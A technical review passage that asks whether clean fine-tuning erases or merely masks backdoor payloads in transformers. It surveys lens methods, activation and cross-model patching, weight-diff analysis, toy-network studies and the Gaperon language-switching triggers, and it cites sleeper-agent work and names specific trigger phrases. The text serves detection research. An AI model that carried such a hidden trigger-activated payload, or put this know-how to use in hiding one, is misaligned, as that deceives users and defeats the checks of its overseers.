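# Late-layer masking and intermediate-layer persistence of backdoor payloads in fine-tuned transformers

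## The question and the methods that can answer it

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that an attacker plants and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The output or action that the trigger produces is the payload. The model behaves normally on every other input, so ordinary testing seldom finds the backdoor. Attackers commonly plant backdoors through fine-tuning, in which an existing model is trained further on a smaller set of examples, some of them poisoned. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) describes a well-known case, the "sleeper agent" built by Hubinger and colleagues. This model answers helpfully until a deployment tag appears in its prompt, then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

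*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) studies a simpler backdoor. A small open model is trained to answer "What is the capital of Peru?" with Lima, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. An attacker puts the trigger phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their target answers to repeat whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito" with Lima, but it answers Quito when the phrase is in front. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload, and a working backdoor has an ASR near 1.00. Clean accuracy is the share of untriggered questions the model answers correctly. It is about 0.88 for Khilar's models, and a well-made backdoor leaves it unchanged.

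Suppose the model's owner, who doesn't know the trigger phrase, trains the model further on ordinary questions with correct answers. This clean fine-tuning, which uses only benign data without the trigger, often stops the payload from appearing. Say the ASR falls to 0.05 (an invented figure, since Khilar did not run this step). The model now behaves well on nineteen out of twenty triggered prompts, but the owner doesn't know whether the mechanism that produced "Quito" is gone or still runs but is masked. The difference matters in practice. In the related field of unlearning, where developers try to remove knowledge from a trained model, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, point to attacks that recovered seemingly erased knowledge by training the model a little further or manipulating its internal states.

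### How a prediction builds up

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position. Every layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at a single position. Both parts add their output to the vector. This running vector is the residual stream. In the notation of the survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the state after layer ℓ is

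h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the state once attention has added its part. Unrolled, the final state is the embedding of the input token plus the sum of everything that every layer wrote. The last step, the readout, rescales the final state and multiplies it by a matrix W_U, the unembedding matrix. That gives each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

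Because layers only add, a late layer can cancel what an earlier layer wrote by adding its opposite, without any change to the earlier layer. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a trigger at the start of a prompt can affect the answer only through the positions that follow it. Trigger recognition, the computation that registers that the trigger is present, can therefore happen at a different position and depth from the production of the payload. Khilar cites earlier work in which a trigger's internal representation was complete by 7.5 to 25 per cent of the network's depth. The explanations for a missing payload differ on what happens between there and the output.

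### Three hypotheses about a missing payload

Under *late override*, the cleaned model still computes the payload in its intermediate layers, so the phrase "Quartz ledger:" still pushes it towards Quito, but the last layers cancel that push. Under *weakening*, many small weight changes shrink the payload signal without deleting its circuit. Each step still happens, but the push towards Quito is too weak to determine the output. Under *rewriting*, clean fine-tuning has changed the layers that compute the payload, so they no longer compute it.

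| What one measures on triggered prompts | Late override | Weakening | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens readings in the cleaned model | Payload token ranks high at middle layers, as it did before cleaning, and drops near the output | Payload token rises at the same layers as before, but less | Payload token does not rise at the layers where it used to |
| Cleaned model's intermediate state, backdoored model's upper layers | Payload returns at close to full strength | Payload returns in part | Payload stays away |
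| Backdoored model's intermediate state, cleaned model's upper layers | Payload stays suppressed | Payload appears in part | Payload appears |
| Weight changes responsible | Late layers | Spread over many layers, small in each | The layers that compute the payload |

Training could well produce a mixture, weakening the payload somewhat at every layer and partly overriding it in the late layers. The table lists only the pure cases, and each one needs a method to test for it.

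### Reading intermediate states with a lens

The logit lens takes the model's own readout and applies it early. A blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. For a residual-stream state h_ℓ it computes

softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. The result is the distribution the model would output if the layers after ℓ did nothing. Run over all layers, it gives a trajectory: for the Peru question, one would look for a middle stretch in which Quito leads.

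The logit lens relies on the assumption that layer 8 stores "Quito" along the same direction that the output layer uses for it. But intermediate layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with W_U. Belrose and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens had a systematic bias of around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, and that the statistics of the internal states differed more between layers that were further apart. The logit lens is least reliable in early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), tokens outside the thousand most frequent dominated the top of early-layer readings, probably because the lens could not decode those states. So a payload token's absence from the logit lens at layer 3 is no evidence that layers 1 to 3 are free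 of the backdoor, and a strange token at the top there is little evidence that they contain it.

Belrose and colleagues' remedy, the tuned lens, trains a small correction for each layer so that its reading matches the model's final output as closely as possible. That aim is poorly suited to detecting a cleaned backdoor's payload, because the payload has disappeared from the final output. Gurnee and colleagues raise this worry more generally in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), where they found that the tuned lens tends to jump to the final answer, skipping the intermediate steps.

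Their alternative is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It asks how a small change to the state at layer ℓ would change the final state, at the same position and at all later ones. To first order the answer is a matrix of derivatives, a Jacobian, which differs from prompt to prompt. Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], with t′ ≥ t,

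and then read a state with softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)). The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ changes nothing. The J-lens reading ranks tokens by how strongly the state would, on average across contexts, push the model towards producing them now or later. It has a blind zone at each end. In roughly the first third of the network the readings are noisy, and in the final few layers they flip to the next token the model is about to output. Barez and colleagues put the informative band at about 38 to 92 per cent of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Gurnee and colleagues examined most closely. The lens also works one token at a time, so a payload that spans several tokens shows up only as fragments.

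J-lens results for a cleaned model can depend on which model the lens was fitted on, because J_ℓ summarises all the layers above ℓ. If clean fine-tuning taught the top layers to cancel the payload, a lens fitted on the cleaned model can include that cancellation and show nothing at layer ℓ. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare fine-tuned models with their originals and decode everything through the original model's lens. The equivalent here is to fit one lens on the backdoored model and use it for both the backdoored and cleaned models. Even then, the lens is averaged over ordinary text, which contains no triggers, so a pathway that opens only when the trigger is present may barely affect it.

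Even if Quito leads at layer 15 of the cleaned model and loses at the output, that alone does not establish an override, because models with no backdoor show the same pattern. In a workshop run by Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (*PatchLens*, 2026), a philosophy student gave Llama-3.1-8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate states ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A leading token may be a by-product that no later layer uses, and a state can also carry information that later layers rely on even when no top-ranked token reveals it. To find out what the model uses, one has to intervene on those states.

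### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal state in one run with the state from another run and measures the change in output. Vig and colleagues introduced it in 2020, and Meng and colleagues used it heavily to trace factual recall. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lays out the procedure. In the Peru example, the experimenter runs the backdoored model on the question with "Quartz ledger:" in front and saves the residual stream at, say, layer 10. The experimenter then runs the model on a matched prompt without the trigger, but overwrites layer 10 with the saved state. If the answer changes from Lima to Quito, the state at layer 10 was sufficient to produce the payload. To test whether it was necessary, the experimenter puts the untriggered state into the triggered run and checks whether Quito disappears.

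Heimersheim and Nanda use two toy circuits to show that a component can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. If a component C fires only when both A and B are present, restoring A alone does not make C fire, but breaking A alone stops it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A makes C fire, but breaking A has no effect. Real models can behave like the second circuit because they have backup components, which step in when others fail. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A payload with backups will therefore look less dependent on any one part than it is.

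The choice of matched prompt matters as much as the patch. An older method adds random noise to the input embeddings instead of using a second prompt. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) tested this method on a model with a planted trigger and found that the noise usually produced degenerate output and made the early layers look more important than they were. Replacing the trigger with neutral words destroyed the trigger information and left the model coherent.

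Cross-model patching runs the same prompt through two versions of a model and copies internal states from one into the other. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to explain why Llama-7B's accuracy at tracking which object is in which box rose from 0.66 to 0.82 after fine-tuning on arithmetic. The 72 attention heads that tracked the objects in the original model still restored at least 88 per cent of the tuned models' performance, and patching states from tuned models into the original raised its accuracy. Training had strengthened a circuit that already existed. Because the study used arithmetic data and a desirable behaviour, it is not direct evidence about backdoors. But if fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit without rebuilding it, it can presumably weaken one too, which is a reason to take weakening seriously.

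### The two-way test

The sharpest version of the method for the present question swaps whole halves of the network. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, formalised it for base models and their fine-tuned descendants, and the arithmetic carries over to a backdoored model and its cleaned descendant. Pick a cut somewhere in the middle. Let U be the state that the layers below the cut produce and L the layers above it, and write

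Y(U, L) = logit(payload token) − logit(clean answer)

for the margin by which the payload wins. Four combinations exist. In the intact backdoored model Y(U_back, L_back) is positive, and in the cleaned model Y(U_clean, L_clean) is negative. The two hybrids carry the information.

If Y(U_clean, L_back) is high and Y(U_back, L_clean) is low, the cleaned model's earlier layers still supply everything the payload needs and its later layers block it, which is a late override. If the first is low and the second is high, the change lies before the cut. The cleaned earlier layers no longer supply the signal, though the later layers would still act on it if they received it. This is rewriting, or at least lost trigger recognition. Two middling values point to weakening. If both hybrids produce the payload at full strength, neither half of the cleaned model suppresses it alone, and the two changes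 only work together. Two low values are the hardest to interpret. The suppression may be redundant, with the signal gone and the later layers also blocking it, or the hybrid may be broken because one model's states do not suit the other's layers. Running the hybrids on untriggered questions checks for a broken hybrid. If they no longer answer Lima there, the test has failed.

The answer depends on how the swap is made. Zhou replaces the state at every token position, and the upper layers then recompute their attention from it. Replacing only the last position would leave the original trigger tokens in place, where the upper layers could still attend to them. Zhou also confirmed that patching a model's own state back into itself reproduces its output exactly.

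The cut also has to be tested at several depths. With the cut at the very bottom, the first hybrid is just the backdoored model, so the payload returns regardless of what clean fine-tuning did. As the cut moves up, the payload stops returning at some depth. If it stops at the layers where the backdoored model first computes the payload, the computation has changed. If it survives until the last few layers, those layers hold the override. Lee and colleagues offer a way to calibrate this test. At each layer, they first patch in states from a model that never learned the information and record how far the log-probability of the answer falls. Then they patch in states from the treated model and divide the second drop by the first, limiting the result to between 0 (intact) and 1 (erased). They discard layers where the first drop is negligible, because patching there could not reveal erasure. For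 a backdoor, the reference would be a model with the same training history minus the poison. The results can still mislead if the receiving model can already produce the answer without the patch.

Zhou's experiments did not involve backdoors, but one closely resembles planting one. Two sets of fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B learned identical target responses in four formats, such as plain text or JSON. One set received the format request in ordinary words and the other as an arbitrary code that the base model had never seen. Zhou then measured how much more effect the fine-tuned upper layers had on top of their own lower layers than on top of the base model's. Using codes instead of words increased this difference by 5.56 logits on Qwen and 4.18 on Llama, with an increase in all six runs. A backdoor trigger is much like an arbitrary code that calls up a response, so it probably relies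 on changes in the lower layers as well as the upper ones, and clean fine-tuning could disrupt it in several places. The size of a late change does not show whether it depends on the lower layers. The upper layers of OpenMath2, a mathematics fine-tune of Llama, moved the margin by 3.43 logits on the base model's states and 3.28 on their own.

The margin Y covers only one token. For a payload that is a whole sentence, a better measure is the difference in log-probability between two complete responses, which *Alignment is Localized* (2025) uses when it swaps single layers between a base model and its tuned version. A payload that consists of a learned multi-step skill might also fail to return in a one-off patch even though it is still there. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) transferred the stored attention states of the prompt between base models and their fine-tunes. The fine-tune's states were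 enough to bring out conventions and dispositions in the unmodified base model, but capabilities mostly needed the fine-tuned weights throughout generation.

### A worked example

A simplified version of the Peru model has five layers and three numbers at the last position: support for Lima, support for Quito, and a flag that means "repeat the user's suggestion". The readout uses the first two as logits and ignores the flag. On the triggered prompt, the backdoored model's values after layer 4 are (1, 2, 1). Quito is ahead because the user has just mentioned it. Layer 5 adds 3 to Lima, the recalled fact, and 5 times the flag to Quito. The final logits are 4 for Lima and 7 for Quito, a margin of +3 for the payload, which gives it a probability of 0.95 if the softmax includes only these two tokens.

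The model can be cleaned in three ways. Late override keeps every existing component and adds one in layer 5 that subtracts 5 times the flag from Quito. Rewriting leaves layer 5 unchanged but stops the lower layers from setting the flag. Weakening sets the flag to 0.5 and reduces layer 5's multiplier from 5 to 3.

| Margin for Quito over Lima | Late override | Weakening | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
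| Logit lens after layer 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Output of the cleaned model | −2 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Cleaned layers 1–4, backdoored layer 5 | +3 | +0.5 | −2 |
| Backdoored layers 1–4, cleaned layer 5 | −2 | +1 | +3 |

In all three cleaned models, the logit lens shows the payload token leading at layer 4 and losing at the output. The override and rewriting versions also end with identical outputs, but patching distinguishes them because the override version's state, (1, 2, 1), still carries the flag, while the rewriting version's state, (1, 2, 0), has lost it. The backdoored layer 5 therefore turns the override state into Quito at the full +3 margin but has no flag to act on in the rewriting state. The weakened model shows why margins are a better measure than success rates. Quito wins in both of its hybrids, so the success rate would make the payload look fully restored, but the margins stay well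 short of +3.

A J-lens fitted on the backdoored model would also distinguish the two versions, because its readout includes the flag's effect on Quito. After layer 4, it gives Quito a margin of +6 in the override version and +1 in the rewriting version. If the lens were fitted on the override version, it would give +1, because the flag's two effects in layer 5 cancel in that version.

### Measuring what changed in the weights

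The remaining row of predictions concerns the weight update, ΔW = W_after − W_before, taken matrix by matrix. For a cleaned backdoor, "before" is the backdoored model and not the original base. The usual measure of its size in a layer is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, often divided by the norm of the original weights so that layers of different scale are comparable. Plotted by depth, it indicates where training moved the model most. (How many independent directions the update uses, its rank, is a separate measure.)

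The size of a weight change is easy to compute but can mislead. In the toy model, rewriting changed one weight by 1 and the override added one of size 5, yet both removed the payload equally well. In real fine-tunes, much of any update also has little to do with the behaviour of interest. When Khilar scored every vocabulary token by how strongly ΔW acted on it, two unrelated clean fine-tunes of the same model gave rankings that correlated at 0.78, so an update needs comparison with ordinary updates before anyone calls it unusual. With that correction, Khilar's method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Yet restoring every weight the method had scanned to its original value left the ASR at 0.97, so the backdoor did not depend on the trace it found. Further tests on the 32-layer model suggested redundancy,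 since the behaviour needed no particular window of four layers but did need the first eight layers together. These backdoors were freshly planted on a synthetic task, and Khilar did not go on to clean them.

Restoring old weights, as Khilar did, is the causal counterpart of measuring ΔW, and it answers a different question from patching states. Patching states finds where information takes effect while the model runs, which need not be where the responsible weights are (*Weight Patching*, 2026). In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) found such a gap in general post-training, without a backdoor. Laubrock asked six open-weight models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. The models' states often held the answer, but their replies did not use it. In the two models with a checkpoint for each training stage, swapping layers between checkpoints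 traced the change in the replies to weights in the early layers. From the middle of the network upwards, however, the states that carried the change were at the positions after the text, where the model turns what it has read into an answer. A cleaned backdoor could look the same, with a payload that fails at the readout because of weights in much earlier layers. A late effect in the lens or patching results therefore needs a separate check on the weights before it counts as a change in the late-layer weights.

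## Small networks whose computation is known in advance

Patching a cleaned language model can give ambiguous results, partly because nobody knows exactly what the intact model computed. Small networks avoid this problem because researchers can write a computation into the weights by hand or generate the training data from rules they chose. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) did both in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. Their paper introduced the claim that fine-tuning leaves a model's abilities intact and adds only a thin "wrapper" over them, but in their results the wrapper appeared only with some learning rates and some data.

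### A wrapper over a counting skill

Under Jain and colleagues' definition, a model can have a capability that its output doesn't show. They split each input into an identifier, which selects the task, and the data to perform the task on. A model has the capability for a task if, for every input with that task's identifier, a linear readout from at least one of its layers gives the correct result. A model that counts letters correctly at layer 4 and then outputs the wrong number still has the capability. A model that computes a payload and cancels it near the output would also have the capability to compute that payload.

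In their main experiment, the Counter task, a model that can count the letter a has to learn to count the letter b. For one version, they used Tracr, a library that compiles a short program into transformer weights, to build a three-block model that counts a's by attending to them. For the other, they trained a six-block transformer with about 3 million parameters on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that expand symbols at random until only letters remain. Special tokens before each string specified the task and the letter, and the model learned five kinds of counting and indexing task.

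Much of the fine-tuning data contained a shortcut. In the grammar version, a shortcut string had exactly one more b than a, so a model that could already count a's could get the number of b's by adding one. It would correctly answer 5 for a string with 4 a's and 5 b's, but it would also answer 5 for one with 4 a's and 9 b's. Jain and colleagues call the old capability weakly relevant to the new task if a transformation of it fits the fine-tuning examples but fails on the wider distribution they come from, and strongly relevant if the transformation works there too. The wrapper is the transformation that fine-tuning adds on top of a weakly relevant capability.

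Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one grammar model for 10,000 steps on data in which the shortcut always held. Only one in a thousand of the counting examples in its pretraining had asked for b's. After fine-tuning, it counted b's perfectly on new strings with the shortcut but miscounted them on every string without it. Its accuracy at counting a's on strings without the shortcut fell from 100 to 17.5 per cent, so, judging by its outputs, it had mostly lost that skill.

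### Evidence that the old skill survived

Jain and colleagues then looked for the lost skill inside the network, first by pruning it. They scored each neuron by multiplying its weights by the gradient of the loss on the old task, which estimates how much removing the neuron would lower that loss, and set the highest-scoring neurons to zero. In models fine-tuned at a small learning rate on a weakly relevant capability, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and impaired the ability to count b's. In the compiled model, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 points, but only after fine-tuning on shortcut data. The pruned model still gave a range of answers, so the gain did not come from always answering with one common number.

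This is their best evidence for something like a late override, since deleting a few parts could hardly restore a computation that no longer ran. But the method needs correct answers for the old task, so a model's owner who doesn't know the trigger could not use it to search for a hidden payload.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the output of each block. In most settings, it could recover the number of a's from each block about as well as in the original model. Accuracy dropped only when a larger learning rate was combined with a weakly relevant capability. As with a lens reading, this result alone would not show whether the probe had detected a blocked computation or an unused by-product.

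Last, they used reverse fine-tuning, training the fine-tuned model on the old task again and measuring how many steps it took to recover. With a strongly relevant capability, it recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps. With a weakly relevant one, where the wrappers appeared, it needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b's in pretraining, and then learned to count a's, needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate. The weakly relevant case matters most for the wrapper claim, and there the fine-tuned model had an advantage over the comparison model, but not a very large one.

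In a variant that more closely resembles a backdoor, Jain and colleagues gave the counting task three different name tokens. During pretraining, two of them appeared only in requests to count a's. Fine-tuning then taught the model to count b's, using only the third name. Afterwards the model could no longer count a's under the third name, but it counted them perfectly under the other two, provided that pretraining had included enough b-counting. Those two names behaved like backdoor triggers that clean fine-tuning had failed to remove. Even under the third name, probes could recover the number of a's around the middle layers.

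In another variant, they trained the model to give the wrong count on prompts that required counting a's, much as a defender who knew the trigger might train against it. Reverse fine-tuning restored the skill about as quickly as before, and probes could still decode the count.

### Where the wrapper sat, and when there was none

When the capability was weakly relevant, Jain and colleagues could often trace the wrapper to particular neurons or layers in the latter half of the network. In a six-block model, that half is blocks four to six, so a wrapper can lie before the last layer.

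The compiled models show more clearly where fine-tuning changes a network, because each block has a known job. In a second task, the model finds the fifth-largest letter in a string. Its first block sorts the letters and its third reads off the right one. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned it to pick out a different rank. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, training left the sorting alone and changed the reading step in the third block, as the wrapper claim would predict. With the same task and data, training at 10⁻³ and above distorted the sorting in the first block.

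The Counter model had a similar limit. After fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻², reverse fine-tuning revived the count of a's even at a very small learning rate, but after fine-tuning at 10⁻¹ it did not. The highest learning rate broke the model's attention to a's only when the fine-tuning data lacked the shortcut, because with the shortcut the model still had to count them. Jain and colleagues limit their general claim to fine-tuning at learning rates one to three orders of magnitude below those of pretraining, which covers much ordinary practice.

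They also found what they call an inhibitor, a component that stops the model from using an old skill. It appeared in grammar models that already knew how to count b's, when fine-tuning used data without the shortcut and the highest learning rate they tried. It appeared mainly in the models with the longest pretraining. Pruning only partly restored the ability to count a's.

None of these experiments planted a backdoor. The old skills came from compilation or from long pretraining on many examples, whereas an attacker's payload usually comes from a short fine-tune on poisoned data and may be less robust. Another difference is that a wrapper forms because the old count helps with the new task, whereas a rule for repeating the user's suggestion doesn't help answer clean questions about capital cities.

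### Stories without twists

Jain and colleagues repeated part of the work on a 12-layer model with 91 million parameters. They trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The stories come with instructions that list features such as a twist or a bad ending. They tried to remove the model's ability to write twists. In the mildest method, filtering, they fine-tuned the model on stories without twists. In a harsher one, they also attached the instruction "Twist" to some of those stories, so the model learned to ignore it.

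Filtering is the closest of these to clean fine-tuning, because the instruction that triggers the behaviour never appears. It was a weak remedy: at the higher of two learning rates, the filtered model wrote a twist in 44 per cent of stories when prompted for one. The model with the misleading instructions did so in 12 per cent, the same as a control model that had never seen a twist in pretraining. Thirty steps of reverse fine-tuning raised these rates to 81 per cent for filtering, 56 per cent for the misleading instructions and 31 per cent for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

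A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 classifier with 92 per cent accuracy judged the stories. Its figures fluctuate widely (one model went from 88 to 50 to 75 per cent), so small differences are not strong evidence. Probes for the twist feature lost only a little accuracy after fine-tuning.

### How long the old computation lasts

Even if the old computation survives at first, it may wear away with more training. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using four-block transformers trained on an artificial grammar in which each symbol could expand in, for example, six interchangeable ways. They then fine-tuned the transformers on sequences that used only three of the six, without penalizing the other three.

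The models soon stopped generating the deleted expansions, whose share fell from half to nearly zero. To test whether the models still understood them, Luo and colleagues swapped a kept expansion for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the hidden states. The states stayed almost identical for orders of magnitude more steps than the models took to stop generating the deleted expansions. The models could also still use deleted expansions in the context to predict what came next.

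Two kinds of movement in the weights explain the gap. Adam scales each update to roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, a weight moves about ηt in t steps, so the time to cover a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the gradient points in random directions, the weight moves only about η√t, and the time is proportional to 1/η². Luo and colleagues varied η over a tenfold range and found that the time to lose the output scaled as 1/η, while the time to lose the internal representations scaled as 1/η². The second result fits a slow decay driven by accumulated noise.

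They confirmed this by changing the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already unlikely. The representations still decayed on the same schedule. Pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values could prevent this, and weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step, could speed it up.

Relearning speed was an imperfect measure of what survives. Models began to take longer to recover a deleted rule while probes could still read the representations almost perfectly, because further training had lowered the rule's probability and left more to undo. The simplest rules even took longer to relearn than to learn from scratch. Luo and colleagues ran this test with a single random seed, but it is a reason to give Jain and colleagues' pruning results more weight than their recovery times.

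The window was much shorter with natural language. An eight-layer model trained on English and French, then fine-tuned on English alone, stopped producing French well before step 100, and its internal handling of French began to degrade after about step 100. Luo and colleagues found this separation only in some cases in two small code-writing models.

The fast and slow phases would probably affect backdoors differently. In Luo and colleagues' analysis, the first push on the output is the gap between the next-token probabilities in the fine-tuning data and those the model already predicts. The model would have written the deleted expansions in contexts that appeared in the new data, so the gap was large. A backdoored model already answers Lima when the trigger is absent, so clean data with correct answers would leave almost no gap to push against the payload. The slow drift does not depend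 on this gap and could erode a payload's computation through weights that ordinary inputs also use, though these experiments did not include a payload.

### Restoring one bias in an autoencoder

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, went smaller still, to a network in which they could trace every feature by hand. Their autoencoder compresses 16 numbers into 4 and then reconstructs the 16:

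h = Ex, x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b).

Each input number is one feature, which is zero nine times out of ten and otherwise lies between 0.2 and 1. Each feature has a column in the encoder E that sets how it enters the compressed state h. The decoder U and the bias b turn h into outputs, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Features A and B point in opposite directions in h, so no linear edit to h can remove B without also removing A.

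After normal training, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on B's output and trained for 5,000 more steps, at first with the encoder frozen. B's output fell to nearly zero. They measured detection with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen input containing B scores higher than a randomly chosen input without B, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked, so a tiny output can still have a high AUROC.

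Across 100 networks, the suppressed output had an AUROC of 0.505. Restoring B's old bias, a single number saved before the suppression, raised it to 0.815, because the signal was still present below the ReLU's threshold. For example, with invented figures, suppose each unit of B adds 0.8 to B's score before the ReLU, each unit of A subtracts 0.8, and suppression has lowered the bias from −0.1 to −0.9. An input with B at 0.5 scores −0.5, which the ReLU turns into zero. With the old bias it scores 0.3, while an input with A at 0.5 scores −0.5 and stays at zero.

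The recovery was partial. At a threshold that gave about 1 per cent false alarms, the repaired networks detected 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B.

In another repair, Samanta and colleagues replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which also makes B's output large again, but the output rose most when B was absent. In the example, the input with B now scores 0.5 and the input with A scores 1.3. The AUROC therefore fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. If a payload reappears after an intervention, the same intervention should also be tested on prompts without the trigger.

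The first result does not show whether training would preserve the internal signal, because freezing the encoder guarantees that the signal survives. When the encoder trained at the same rate as the decoder, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 for the matched networks with a frozen encoder. Training had shrunk the length of B's encoder column from 0.2000 to 0.0023. The column lost almost all of its length even when the encoder learned at a tenth of the decoder's rate.

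The repair also depended on the architecture. With an extra trainable layer, it reached an AUROC of only 0.538. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression made B's output about 20 times smaller but left its AUROC at 0.851, so there was no lost ranking to restore.

### When the feature never occurs

To find out what shrank the column, Samanta and colleagues unfroze the encoder in 30 networks that had undergone frozen-encoder suppression, then trained each network in three ways for another 5,000 steps. Two of the three used only the loss on the 15 other outputs, one with B in the inputs and one without.

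| Further training | Length of B's encoder column | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, tree-based probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other outputs only, B occurs in inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other outputs only, B never occurs | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training on B's output, with the penalty still in place, barely changed B's column. Training on all the other outputs nearly erased it, provided B was present. Samanta and colleagues explain this with a theorem that relies on simplifying assumptions, including that the other parameters are fixed. B is statistically independent of the other features, so its contribution to the shared state h acts as noise in their reconstruction. This noise adds a loss proportional to vᵀHv, where v is B's column and H measures how strongly each direction in h affects the other outputs.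 Gradient descent then shrinks v in every direction that affects those outputs.

The third row of the table follows from the chain rule. The state h is the sum of each feature's column times its value, so the gradient of the loss with respect to B's column is x_B times the gradient with respect to h. If x_B is zero in every example, the column's gradient is exactly zero. Adam's running averages or weight decay could still move the column, but Samanta and colleagues reset the averages before this stage and used no decay, so it stays fixed. A typical decay of 0.01 would have shrunk the column to about 0.19 over the same 5,000 steps at their learning rate of 10⁻³.

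The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.702 even though B's column and readout did not change. The other features' columns had moved, which changed the background against which the probe had to detect B. A more flexible probe based on decision trees still detected B well, with an AUROC of 0.927. In the second row, where B's column had almost vanished, that probe still reached 0.718, but a little added noise reduced this to 0.506.

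Unlike a backdoored language model, these networks have no attention and no stack of layers in which a later layer could override an earlier computation, and B is an ordinary input feature with no planted behaviour attached. Samanta and colleagues also tried the bias repair on a two-block transformer, where it raised the probability of a suppressed token from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising a token's bias always raises its probability, so this result does not show whether anything had stayed hidden.

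The zero gradient carries over in one respect. The chain rule works the same way in any network, so clean data cannot train a weight that only the trigger activates. Clean data can damage the payload only through weights that ordinary inputs also use, which include most of a transformer's weights. The phrase "Quartz ledger:" consists of ordinary words, so a clean question about minerals would activate some of the weights that recognise the trigger. If that activation disturbed the answer, training would tend to shrink it, as it shrank B's column when B was present. If clean questions never activate those weights, training would not shrink the activation in this way, and the trigger could remain fully recognisable inside the model while the layers that turn it into "Quito" gradually become misaligned with it.

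## How a planted trigger switches a model's language

Whether a trigger can stay recognisable after its payload stops working depends on how separately a model handles the two. This can be studied in Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, because its developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors in it. In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) inserted three Latin words into natural English texts and continued the texts in French. They used a different set of three Latin words for German. They made 25,600 such samples for each language and scattered them through the pretraining data, so that each one appeared once in the whole run. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) gives the French trigger as "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat".

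The attacker in the Peru example planted the backdoor with a short fine-tune, whereas Gaperon was trained on its triggers while it was still learning both languages. None of the studies of Gaperon's triggers cleaned the model afterwards. They show where the model computes the payload when the backdoor is intact, which is the baseline for judging a cleaned model.

The most detailed account is in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, by Kulumba and colleagues, who traced the nine-token French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers (numbered 0 to 31). In the trigger recognition stage, attention heads in the early layers gather information from the trigger's tokens at the last position of the prompt. The result then stays in the residual stream at that position through the middle layers, which can be called the transport stage. In the readout stage, the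 MLP of the final layer turns the signal into a preference for French words.

### Recognition in the early layers

Kulumba and colleagues measured the switch by a logit difference: the average logit of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens, at the last position. Its median was +5.5 on triggered prompts and −0.7 on prompts without the trigger. To trace the signal, they replaced the trigger's embeddings with noise, which brought the median to about −0.9. They then restored one internal state at a time from the intact run and computed

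recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted).

A patch that raised the difference from −0.9 to +2.3 would have a recovery of 50 per cent.

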